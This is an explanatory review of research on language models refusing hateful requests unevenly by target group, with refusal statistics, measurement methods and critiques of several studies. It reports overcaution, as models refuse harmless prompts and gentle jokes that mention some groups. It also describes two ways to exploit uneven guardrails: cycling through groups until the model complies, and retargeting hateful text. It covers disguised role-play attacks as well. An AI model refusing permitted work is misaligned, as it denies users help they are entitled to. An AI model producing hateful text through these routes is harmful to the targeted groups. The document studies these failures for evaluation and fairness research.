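# Selective refusal by demographic group as a loophole in language model guardrails

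## What does it mean for a guardrail to refuse selectively?

A large language model refuses selectively when it rejects a harmful request that names one demographic group but fulfils the same request when it names another. For instance, a model refuses a user who asks for stereotypes about Mexican people but gives a list to one who asks about French people. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) used this example to introduce the problem in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, then measured it in three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

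A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop a model from producing harmful text. Uneven guardrails raise a fairness concern because they protect some groups less than others. They also raise a security concern because someone who wants hateful text can look for groups the model will write it about.

### Where a request can stop

Developers can stop a request for hateful text at several points, starting with the model itself. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developers train it further on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Refusals are tendencies learned mostly in this later training, and the model contains no list of requests it must decline. Its reply to a new request depends on what it learned from the examples, and it may have learned to respond to the name of the group.

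Developers also give models written instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks these instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules override everything else. Below them come OpenAI's messages to the model, then those of the company that builds an application on it, then those of the user. A firm that runs a homework helper could therefore forbid jokes about nationalities, and a pupil's request for one should not override the ban. But a written rule works only as far as the model follows it. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and concedes that the released ones do not yet fully do so.

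A third kind of safeguard is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt or the model's reply and blocks what it classifies as harmful. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for Gemini developers, hate speech is one of five categories with an adjustable filter. The filter estimates the probability that a text belongs to the category, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. Because the filter doesn't measure severity, a vicious text can pass if it is hard to classify. When the filter blocks something, the developer's program receives an error code instead of a reply. Reading everything with a large guard model is slow and expensive, so OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using smaller, faster classifiers to pick out what the large one should assess.

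Developers combine these safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, which the International AI Safety Report (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the particular combination tested. The attack-resistance tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that classifiers make the finished product much harder to attack. Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so tests on the default settings mainly measure what the model learned in training. To account for the filters, Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, once with them off and once with them blocking only high-probability cases. Studies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually measure trained refusals alone.

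### Target, requester and neutral mention

A request can involve a demographic group in three ways. The group can be the target group, meaning that the requested text is about it. It can be the requester's identity, meaning that the user belongs, claims to belong or seems to belong to it. Or the request can mention the group without hostility towards it and without any claim about who is asking.

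Selective refusal, as defined here, depends on which group a request targets, and refusing protects that group. When refusal depends on the requester's group instead, it usually works against the requester. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, ordinary sentence openings from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response. Only the signals about the user changed. In some prompts the user stated a race or nationality, and in others the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English. Stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate, while writing in dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero. The extra refusals protected nobody and denied harmless help to users who said they were Black.

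Neutral mentions of a demographic group can trigger refusals too. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8 per cent of prompts with the phrase "Black person". Gemini refused none of the same prompts in either language.

Whether a refusal rate is too high or too low depends on what the model was asked to do. A rate of 18 per cent would be alarmingly low for requests to insult a group, but alarmingly high for harmless sentences that mention it. GPT-5.2's refusals involving Black people are not evidence of strong protection, because the sentences it refused were harmless.

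Mixing hateful and harmless prompts in one average causes a subtler error, which Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, corrected for in an audit of 21 open-weight models. Suppose a test has 100 prompts about group A, 90 of them hateful, and 100 about group B, 50 of them hateful. A model refuses 80 per cent of hateful prompts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, whichever group they name. It will refuse 73 prompts about A and 45 about B. That looks like a large bias, and it comes entirely from the choice of prompts. The correction weights each group's two refusal rates by the make-up of the whole test:

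adjusted refusal rate = (rate on hateful prompts × hateful share of the test) + (rate on harmless prompts × harmless share of the test)

With 70 per cent of all 200 prompts hateful, both groups have a refusal rate of 59 per cent and the apparent bias disappears. In the real data the distortion was smaller, at up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

### The identity swap

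The clearest way to isolate the effect of the target group is to change only the group. For example, a user could send a mild request such as "Write a joke about how Norwegians are too stingy to tip," then send it again with "Portuguese people" in place of "Norwegians." If the model writes one joke and declines the other, the nationality is the only difference between the two requests.

One such pair is weak evidence, because a model's output is partly random and may differ when the same request is repeated. Khorramrouz and Levy therefore wrote 800 templates with a blank for the group and filled each blank with 41 groups in turn, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, which gave 32,800 prompts. They favoured short, generic templates because longer ones tend to contain details that fit only some groups. They sent each prompt once, so chance still affects any single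 comparison, but it has much less effect on totals over hundreds of templates.

Some studies balance the number of prompts per group without swapping group names within the same prompt. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) built 43,961 attack prompts in English and Portuguese, about 2,000 per group in each language. Each group's prompts were based on hateful texts about that group, which makes them more realistic than a template with a blank. However, a gap between two groups may partly reflect differences between the source texts.

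Even a perfect swap of one group's name for another holds only the rest of the wording constant. As Al Hasan and Biswas point out, identical phrases can do very different amounts of harm depending on whom they target. A gap in refusals shows that the model responds to the group's name, but not whether it should.

### Refusal, partial refusal and compliance

Khorramrouz and Levy sort replies into three classes. In a refusal, the model explicitly declines and does not do what the user asked. In compliance, it fulfils the request. In a partial refusal, it fulfils the request but adds a disclaimer, an ethical remark or some element of refusal. For example, it might warn that stereotypes are unfair and then tell the requested joke about stingy Norwegians.

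How a researcher counts these mixed replies can reverse a result. Take 100 harmful requests about each of two invented groups:

| | Refusals | Partial refusals | Compliance | Failures, counting partial refusals | Failures, not counting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Group B | 70 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

Group A is the less-protected group on one count and group B on the other, from exactly the same replies.

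The stricter count makes more sense for measuring whether someone can obtain hateful text, since a user can easily delete a disclaimer. Brito and colleagues take this view and treat harmful text as a failure whatever accompanies it. But the stricter count can overstate failures. The sample partial refusal in Khorramrouz and Levy's instructions to human annotators consists largely of advice about balance and credible sources, which is of little use to someone seeking hateful text.

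Al Hasan and Biswas avoid some of this problem by judging whether the reply does harm. They distinguish between refusals, safe compliance (which includes replies that correct a hateful premise), and unsafe compliance. Similarly, the main score in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra is the share of replies that stay within the company's policies, whether or not the model refused. A model can engage with a request without producing what the user wanted, so a low refusal rate alone does not show that the model is dangerous.

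### Three rates

Most results on this subject use one of three measures. The counts below are for a hypothetical model that receives 200 harmful prompts, all written to get past its guardrail, and 100 harmless ones. It produces harmful content in reply to 50 of the harmful prompts and refuses 12 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence rate | replies without harmful content ÷ adversarial prompts | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% |
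| Harmful compliance rate | replies with harmful content ÷ harmful prompts | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% |
| Over-refusal rate | refusals of harmless prompts ÷ harmless prompts | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% |

Adversarial prompts are designed to defeat a guardrail, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Defence rate and harmful compliance rate add up to 100 per cent on a single set of prompts, but they are not comparable across different sets, because they depend heavily on how adversarial the prompts are. Brito and colleagues, who disguised their requests, measured an overall defence rate of 24 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements without such disguises, Al Hasan and Biswas found harmful compliance below 1 per cent for most of the models they tested. The two studies tested different models, but the prompts probably explain much of such a large difference.

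Neither measure of harm means much without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refused every message would have a perfect defence rate but be useless.

### Language models as judges

The 615,454 replies that Brito and colleagues collected are too many for people to read, so researchers use another language model to label them. This model, called a judge, receives the request, the reply and a description of the possible labels, and it returns a label. Judges make mistakes and may share the blind spots of the models they grade, so researchers have people label a sample and compare those labels with the judge's.

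Simple searches for phrases such as "I can't help" are unreliable for identifying refusals, because some replies open with a refusal and then do what the user asked. Brito and colleagues had three judge models vote on each reply. The majority vote matched the human label on 90.5 per cent of the 2,112 replies that people had also labelled.

Khorramrouz and Levy identified the obvious refusals by their wording and had each model classify the rest of its own replies. They checked 500 results against two human annotators using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and reaches 100 per cent when there are none. The score was about 98 per cent for refusals but only 52 to 58 per cent for compliance and partial refusal. The lower figures are rough because few replies in the sample belonged to those two classes, but the models clearly did not distinguish the two reliably.

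Al Hasan and Biswas found the same weakness when they compared two judges from different developers. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but the correlation for harmful compliance was 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11 per cent by one judge's ratings and 1.12 per cent by the other's, a tenfold difference for the same replies. Refusal counts are therefore fairly reliable, but counts of how often a model produced hateful text need wider margins of error, and these counts matter more for assessing whether the guardrail can be beaten.

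### Two ways to use the gap

Khorramrouz and Levy describe two ways a malicious user could exploit selective refusal. The direct way is to ask for hateful text about a less-protected group. This takes no technical skill, because the user can try different groups until the model complies. The harm then falls on whichever group the guardrail protects poorly.

The other way is an indirect attack. The user obtains hateful text about the less-protected group, then has the model change the target to a group it had refused to attack. This harms people the guardrail had seemed to protect. Whether the attack works depends on how the model handles requests to rewrite existing text, which a test of direct requests does not measure.

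## Do models refuse the same hateful request more often for some groups than for others?

They do, at least among the 2024 and 2025 models that researchers have tested most closely. The most direct evidence comes from Khorramrouz and Levy, whose paper was posted in October 2025 and published in *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In their tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B generally refused more often when a request targeted a historically marginalised group than when the identical request targeted a majority group.

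Khorramrouz and Levy adapted their 800 templates from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, most of them synthetic. One template is a request for an essay on why people of some nationality should not hold important jobs in technology firms. They filled each template with 41 groups: five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities (three from each of seven world regions). This produced 32,800 prompts about single groups. Another 9,600 prompts combine two identities, such as "Mexican men". Each of the 24 combinations appears in a random half of the templates.

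### Which groups get the most refusals

| Attribute | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women | GPT-4o had no significant gap |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French | Other high-ranking nationalities varied |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, followed by atheists and Christians | Same pattern in all models |
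| Sexual orientation | No consistent group | Heterosexuals | Each model protected a different group most |

Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model. The others near the top were Chinese and Iranians in GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese in Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians in Gemini. Writing "Jewish people" instead of "Jews" made no significant difference. Turning on Gemini's safety filter at its high-probability setting hardly changed the mix of replies.

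Models don't always refuse hateful requests more often when the target is a minority. Taoists are a small minority in most English-speaking countries, yet all three models refused requests about them less often than requests about any other religion. This ranking comes from largely undisguised requests and may not hold for the adversarial ones that Brito and colleagues used.

GPT-4o's treatment of gender is the only case in which Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant gap. They give a p-value of 0.087 in their text and 0.209 in their appendix, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the appendix figure matches their published test statistic (a chi-square of 10.87 with 8 degrees of freedom). The test may still have missed a small gap, because it treats all the replies as unrelated even though every gender appeared in the same 800 templates. Comparing the replies template by template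 would pick up smaller differences.

### How wide the gaps are

With thousands of prompts, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap has to be measured separately. One standard measure, Cramér's V, is 0 when the group makes no difference to the type of reply and 1 when it completely determines the type. Converting the published test statistics gives about 0.33 for gender in Llama and 0.04 for gender in GPT-4o. With Gemini's filters off, the other values fall between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. By the usual conventions these are mostly small to moderate effects, meaning that the group named changes the odds of a refusal but rarely determines whether the model refuses.

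A more intuitive picture comes from the templates that a model refused for every group within an attribute. Khorramrouz and Levy isolated these in order to compare the length of refusals, and their totals work out as follows:

| Templates refused for every group, out of 800 | 5 genders | 5 sexual orientations | 21 nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 644 | 407 | 430 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 494 | 643 | 446 |
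| Llama 3.1 70B | 301 | 455 | 292 |

GPT-4o fully refused 430 templates for all 21 nationalities. On the other 370, or 46 per cent, it gave something other than a full refusal for at least one nationality. Llama did so on 508 templates, or 64 per cent.

These percentages overstate selective refusal because they include templates that a model was willing to fulfil for every group. They also include templates where a model complied only by chance, which is more likely over 21 requests than over one. But the percentages are close to what matters to a malicious user who doesn't care which nationality the text is about, since that user can try them all. Some of the responses would be partial refusals, which vary a lot in usefulness.

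Of the 500 replies that people labelled, about 86 per cent were still full refusals, 10 per cent were partial refusals and 4 per cent complied. Llama complied about twice as often as the other models.

The gap between groups may nearly vanish when requests are blunt. *PersonaHate* (2026) sent three models 3,400 direct requests each for hate speech about 34 groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them, so neither model treated any group differently. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2 per cent, so roughly 130 requests got through. With only 100 requests per group, these could in principle be concentrated on two or three groups. Khorramrouz and Levy tested different models, so the bluntness of the requests may not be the only reason for the higher refusal rates here. Still, selective refusal seems likely to be mostly a problem with borderline requests, such as those for stereotypes,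 jokes and one-sided essays.

### Combining two identities

When Khorramrouz and Levy combined two identities with high refusal rates, GPT-4o and Llama typically refused requests about the pair at a rate between the rates for each identity alone. If the models had added up their sensitivity to each label, the pair's rate would have been higher than both. Mexican transgender men, for example, would have drawn more refusals than either Mexicans or transgender men.

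When two identities each had a low refusal rate, the rate for their combination depended on gender. The rate for "American men" and similar pairs matched the lower of the two individual rates, while the rate for pairs with "women" matched the higher one.

The most informative combinations pair a group that draws many refusals with one that draws few. Adding a transgender identity to a low-refusal nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate significantly. The effect was stronger in GPT-4o than in Llama, and some of GPT-4o's combined rates exceeded its rate for transgender people alone. This is a little surprising because GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly between genders when requests mentioned gender alone.

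Adding "men" or "women" to a nationality or religion with a high refusal rate usually produced a rate between those of the two identities alone. The only exception was Mexican women. Across all these mixed pairs, the rate differed significantly from the majority identity's rate but not from the marginalised identity's. The marginalised identity therefore tends to affect the rate more, and adding "men" to "Mexican" removes little of the protection.

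### Longer refusals for men

Khorramrouz and Levy also compared the lengths of refusals. They used only the templates that a model had refused for every group within an attribute, so differences in length could not come from differences in the requests. Length varied significantly between groups for every model and attribute except sexual orientation in Llama. On average, refusals were longest when the target was men.

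The length of a refusal sometimes depended more on the attribute than on the group. GPT-4o's refusals averaged 111 tokens (words or pieces of words) for requests about gender, 28 for religion and 20 for nationality. Twenty tokens is room for little more than a stock apology, while 111 is enough to add an explanation or offer to help with something else. Llama's refusals were short throughout, and Gemini's averaged over 100 tokens for all three attributes.

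This difference is hard to interpret because Khorramrouz and Levy did not analyse the content of the longer refusals. The refusals of requests about men may contain fuller explanations or just more padding. A long refusal protects the target no better than a short one. The finding shows that GPT-4o can refuse requests about different genders at similar rates but still respond to them differently.

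### How reliable these measurements are

Khorramrouz and Levy sent each prompt only once, so chance affects the refusal rates slightly. With 800 replies per group from each model, a group's measured rate would usually be within 3.5 percentage points of its true value, even at a true rate of 50%, where chance variation is largest. Chance could therefore change the order of groups with similar rates, such as the third and fourth most protected nationalities. It cannot explain the overall differences between groups, which had p-values below 0.001 in every case except gender in GPT-4o.

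The automatic classifier is a bigger problem. It recognised refusals far better than compliance or partial refusal. It often labelled compliance as partial refusal because it treated parts of a reply as signs of reluctance when human readers did not. Even the two human annotators agreed on only about half of the partial refusals.

The findings about refusal rates, including those for Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, are therefore reliable. Findings that depend on counting compliance are less reliable. These include the findings that models complied most often with requests about heterosexuals and that Llama complied twice as often as the other two models. The Llama comparison has a further weakness because each model classified its own replies, so the three were not assessed by the same classifier.

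The prompts were all in English, and some evidence suggests that the pattern could be quite different in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English but not in Swahili, and 104 of them concerned race or ethnicity. The English refusal rate was 11.8 per cent for "Asian person" and 8.9 per cent for "Jewish person". Because these prompts were harmless, the result can't show how GPT-5.2 would handle hateful requests in Swahili, but it suggests that sensitivity to a group's name may not carry over between languages.

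### Jokes that change direction

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked models for a joke told by a speaker from one group about a target from another. They then swapped the two groups, leaving everything else the same, to test whether models refuse more often in one direction than in the other.

The study used 33 identities in ten categories, including race, religion, disability, wealth and profession. Speakers and targets always came from the same category, so there were 121 ordered pairs. With 80 templates and five models, the total was 48,400 requests. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.

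Their main measure is the asymmetric refusal rate:

asymmetric refusal rate = | RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) |

RR(A→B) is the share of requests a model refuses when A is the speaker and B is the target. Averaged over the four models other than Grok 4, the refusal rate was 71 per cent when an American joked about a Chinese person and 41 per cent when a Chinese person joked about an American. The asymmetric refusal rate for this pair is therefore |71 − 41| = 30 percentage points.

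Kim and colleagues defined refusal more broadly than Khorramrouz and Levy did. They counted any reply that lacked the requested joke as a refusal, even if the model had written a friendlier joke without saying so, and they ignored disclaimers. This gave the judge, GPT-4o, a simpler question to answer, and a human annotator agreed with it on 96.9 per cent of 1,540 replies. When Llama 3 70B relabelled all the replies, the asymmetry ran in the same direction in 42 of 44 pairs, and the gap in the other two was below 5 points.

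The table gives the widest gap in several categories, in percentage points. The direction shown is the one with more refusals.

| Speaker → target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy → poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied → physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Straight → gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
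| White → Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| American → Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Skinny → fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Male → female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist → Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

These are the extremes, and some pairs show almost no asymmetry. For Christians and atheists, the gap averaged 3.5 points over the five models.

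The models tended to refuse jokes that "punch down", meaning they make fun of people with less power, and to write jokes that "punch up" at people with more. This extended to professions. Averaged over the same four models, the refusal rate was 47 per cent for a lawyer's joke about a janitor and 20 per cent for a janitor's joke about a lawyer. The difference was often smaller for religion, at 73 per cent for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60 per cent for the reverse.

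The way GPT-4o refused also depended on who was joking about whom. When a White speaker was to joke about a Black person, it flatly refused in 62.7 per cent of cases. With the roles reversed, it flatly refused in 25 per cent of cases and offered a substitute joke in 47.5 per cent.

Kim and colleagues' headline figures are only partly evidence about hateful requests, because they pool two kinds of template. Half of the 80 templates are openly malicious requests for jokes that mock or belittle, and the other half are requests for something light-hearted or harmless. At least some of the asymmetry must come from the harmless requests. Claude's gap of 67.5 points between wealthy and poor people amounts to 54 templates. Only 40 templates are malicious, so even if Claude had refused all of them in one direction and none in the other, at least 14 of the 54 would have to be harmless. Claude therefore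 refused to write some gentle jokes about poor people for wealthy speakers, though it would write the same jokes about wealthy people for poor speakers. This is over-refusal, which is a different failing from writing hateful text about the rich.

Grok 4's gaps were much smaller, at 10 points or less in every row except race. Its gap between Black and White people was 25 points, wider than Claude's. Kim and colleagues included Grok 4 because they regarded it as less restricted. A small gap isn't evidence of good protection, since a model that wrote every requested joke would have a gap of zero.

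### What naming the speaker changes

Swapping the two groups changes the speaker and the target at the same time, so the asymmetric refusal rate can't tell which of them the model is reacting to. To separate them, Kim and colleagues sent another 13,200 requests that named a target but no speaker. The speaker effect is the difference that naming a speaker makes:

SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

A negative value means that the model refuses less often once it knows who is telling the joke. Putting the two formulas together splits the gap into a part due to the target and a part due to the speaker:

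RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) = [RR(B) − RR(A)] + [SE(A→B) − SE(B→A)]

The published figures allow this calculation for skinny and fat people in GPT-4o. The total gap is 43.75 points. Naming a skinny speaker lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, and naming a fat speaker lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by 1.25. The speaker part is therefore −10 − (−1.25) = −8.75, which leaves 52.5 for the target part. So the asymmetry for this pair is selective refusal by target group. GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people far more often than jokes about skinny people when no speaker was named, and naming the speakers narrowed the gap slightly.

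Stating the speaker's identity affected refusals most when people joked about their own group. When the speaker was described as fat, GPT-4o's refusals of jokes about fat people fell by 45 points. The leniency extended beyond marginalised groups, as refusals fell by 33.75 points in GPT-4o and 36.25 in Claude when White speakers joked about White people. Grok 4 showed little of this effect, apart from drops of 11 to 19 points for Black, Hispanic and Jewish speakers.

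The models also refused some speakers less often overall. Identifying the speaker as blind lowered refusals by an average of 15.6 points across the pairs tested, and identifying the speaker as a janitor lowered them by an average of 15.4. But identifying the speaker as straight raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points, and identifying the speaker as White raised DeepSeek's refusals of jokes about Hispanic people by 16.25.

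The evidence is weaker for jokes about other groups than for jokes about one's own. Testing 88 such pairs of speaker and target on five models gave 440 comparisons, of which 36 were statistically significant at the usual threshold. About 22 would be expected by chance if naming the speaker had no effect. Some of the 36 also don't fit an explanation based on power. For example, Claude refused jokes about Christians more often when the speaker was Muslim or Hindu.

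Depending on the template, the speaker in these tests is either a user who claims an identity or a character whose point of view the requested joke should take. The speaker effect therefore mixes the identities of requesters and fictional narrators, which a model might reasonably treat differently.

Kim and colleagues also gave the models finished jokes and asked about the speaker's intentions. The models judged the intent malicious 73.1 per cent of the time when a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, but 44.3 per cent of the time when a Black speaker told a White listener the same joke. This fits with models attributing worse motives to speakers from more powerful groups, though it doesn't prove that judgements about intent cause the uneven refusals.

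### Requests to change a face

Image models also refuse unevenly across groups. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models to alter 1,002 computer-generated faces so that each person looked Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and gay or straight, making eight requests per face. Such a request isn't hateful in the way a demand for insults is, but it invites the model to draw a stereotype.

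OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused between 17 and 30 per cent of the requests, depending on which collection the face came from. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused almost none, and Qwen's open-weight model refused none. The OpenAI model refused requests for "gay" more often than requests for "straight", which matches the pattern in text. The results for race followed that pattern less closely, with more refusals for Asian and Hispanic faces than for Black or White ones.

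Datta and colleagues also sent the same request for the same face five times under identical conditions, and the OpenAI model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The refusal rates of 17 to 30 per cent count only requests that produced no image in five tries, so a user who tried once would have been refused more often and could have got past some refusals by asking again. Some apparent selective refusal in tests that send each request once may be this kind of inconsistency.

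Small changes in wording also had a large effect on refusal rates. In a separate experiment, Datta and colleagues asked for faces with or without a criminal record. With the first wording, the OpenAI model refused 79.3 per cent of requests to make someone look Black with a criminal record, but only 17.3 per cent of requests to make someone look Black without one. The pictures it did produce often contained mugshot backgrounds and police placards, so the researchers revised the request to forbid such props. With the revised wording, both the OpenAI and the Google model complied more than 97 per cent of the time.

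## Which groups are least protected when someone is trying to get past the guardrail?

In the largest test of disguised attacks, models protected disabled people least in both English and Portuguese. However, the attacks on this group may have been harder to recognise than those on other groups.

The tests in the previous section mostly used plain requests, but a user who expects a refusal is more likely to disguise what they want. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) wrote 43,961 prompts to imitate such users. *MiJaBench*, the January version of their paper, reported results for 12 open-weight models. The July version, *Safety Is Not Universal*, covers 14 models, some of them proprietary. The 12 open-weight models are four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The smallest in each family has 1–2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), and the largest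 has 27–70 billion.

### How the attacks work

The prompts target 16 minority groups and no majority groups. Thirteen of the groups appear in the English prompts and nine in the Portuguese, with six in both.

Every prompt began as a hateful statement about the group. The English statements come from ToxiGen and the Portuguese ones from a similar collection, ToxSyn. Brito and colleagues did not translate between the languages, because an insult in one may mean nothing in the other. They used a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to turn each statement into a request for prejudiced text, placed in one of 21 types of story setting and framed in one of four ways.

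How often an attack worked depended heavily on the framing and hardly at all on the story setting. All groups received the same four framings, so framing is unlikely to explain the differences between groups.

### Defence rates by group

In the published version, defence rates for two groups in the same model differed by up to 42 percentage points. The widest gap in January was 33 points. For the groups that can be compared across languages, the table shows how many percentage points each group's defence rate was above or below the average in January.

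| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +10.7 | +3.7 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.4 | +3.0 |
| Muslims | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Jews | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| Native peoples | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Women | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Disabled people | −6.5 | −3.4 |

Models protected Black people most and disabled people least in both languages, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 17 points in English to 7 in Portuguese. Models also protected elderly people poorly, though only the Portuguese prompts include them. The middle of the ranking is less consistent across languages. Muslims rank above Jews in English and slightly below them in Portuguese.

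The largest models had wider gaps between groups than the average model. In English, each one's defence rate was at least 15 points above its own average for Black people and 9 to 12 points below it for people with mental disabilities.

Despite these gaps, protection is very weak for every group. Qwen3-32B had a defence rate of 31 per cent for Black people, 9 per cent for people with physical disabilities and 7 per cent for people with mental disabilities. Disguised prompts therefore produced harmful text about Black people 69 per cent of the time and about people with mental disabilities 93 per cent of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about 1.4 attempts on average to get harmful text about Black people and 1.1 for people with mental disabilities, so changing the target saves little effort.

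Errors by the judge models probably don't explain the gaps, since errors that affected all groups equally would make the gaps look smaller. The judges may be worse at detecting contempt for disabled people than at detecting racism. If so, they would have labelled some hateful replies as safe, and disabled people would be even less protected than the figures suggest.

### Are the attacks equivalent?

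Brito and colleagues describe the attacks as identical and attribute the gaps solely to the target group. But the prompts for each group came from 2,000 different statements about that group, and those statements may differ between groups in more than the group's name. If the statements about disabled people tended to be condescending and the ones about Black people openly hostile, a model that reacted only to open hostility would defend Black people more often, even if the group itself had no effect on its response.

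The scoring could make this problem worse because the judges had instructions to treat every request as malicious. A model that fulfilled a mild request would usually fail, just as if it had fulfilled a vicious one.

To contrast Mexican and Chinese targets, Brito and colleagues print two prompts sent to Llama 3.3 70B that share a framing and a type of setting but ask for very different things. The prompt about Mexicans asks for a policy that restricts where they may settle, partly on genetic grounds, and the model refused. The prompt about Chinese people asks for a handicap in an imaginary race, and the model complied but added a call for sensitivity. The model might have refused the settlement policy and accepted the handicap whichever nationality was named.

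The groups also overlap. One sample prompt listed under Middle Eastern people comes from a statement about Muslims, whom the benchmark treats as a separate group.

The differences may also come from Qwen3-235B, the model that wrote the attacks. It has its own guardrail, and if that guardrail restricted attacks on some groups more than others, the model may have written vaguer prompts about those groups.

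Brito and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the gaps by recalculating the defence rates 1,000 times from random resamples of the prompts. The typical uncertainty was about 2 points in either direction, far smaller than the main gaps. They also report that no group ever switched between above and below average under resampling. This can't be strictly true, because about 31 per cent of the English confidence intervals include zero. More importantly, resampling the same prompts can't show whether one group's prompts are milder than another's.

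An identity swap would test this directly if researchers left out the attacks whose stereotype doesn't fit the new group. A few hundred usable pairs would be enough to detect a 17-point gap. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the group and how much from the wording. Wording seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the swaps in the previous section produced gaps of similar size or larger with everything else held constant. However, those gaps were mostly between minorities and majorities, and no swap there compared disabled people with another minority.

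### Does scale widen the gap?

Brito and colleagues conclude that larger models protect groups less equally. They measure this by the standard deviation of the defence rate across groups, which is roughly how far a typical group is from the model's average. Between the smallest and largest Qwen 3 models, the overall defence rate rose from 2 to 16 per cent and the standard deviation rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

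A model that defends nobody scores as perfectly equal on this measure, because a defence rate of 0 per cent for every group gives a standard deviation of 0. A model with an average of 2 per cent also has little room for differences, since no group can be more than 2 points below the average. Brito and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the equality of the smallest Qwen and Gemma models artificial.

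One way to allow for the different averages is to divide the standard deviation by the defence rate:

relative spread = standard deviation across groups ÷ average defence rate

The table also shows the standard deviation that chance would produce with 2,000 prompts per group if a model treated every group the same.

| Model | Defence rate | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from chance (points) | Relative spread |
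|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24% | about 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.16 |

Qwen's standard deviation grew more than fifteenfold, but its relative spread only doubled. Most of the small model's spread could be due to chance, so the true relative spread probably more than doubled.

The gap between groups widened because some gained much more protection than others, and no group seems to have lost any. All groups must have been close to 2 per cent in the smallest Qwen model, because they varied so little. People with mental disabilities therefore gained about 5 points by the largest model, while Black people gained nearly 30.

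Llama 3.2 1B is the exception. It is the smallest Llama model tested, but it has a higher defence rate than Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B and the lowest relative spread in the table. Brito and colleagues take this as proof that a small model can protect groups fairly evenly, and they blame the gap on how developers train larger models. But Llama 3.2 1B's absolute spread is almost the same as Qwen3-32B's, which suggests a simpler explanation, that gaps appear once a model defends anyone at all. Larger Qwen and Gemma models have wider gaps at least partly because they defend more.

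The evidence about size is also weaker than three families of four models would suggest, because only the Qwen and Gemma families each stay within one generation. The Llama models come from three releases (3.2 for the two smallest, then 3.1 and 3.3), so differences between them may reflect changes in training as well as size.

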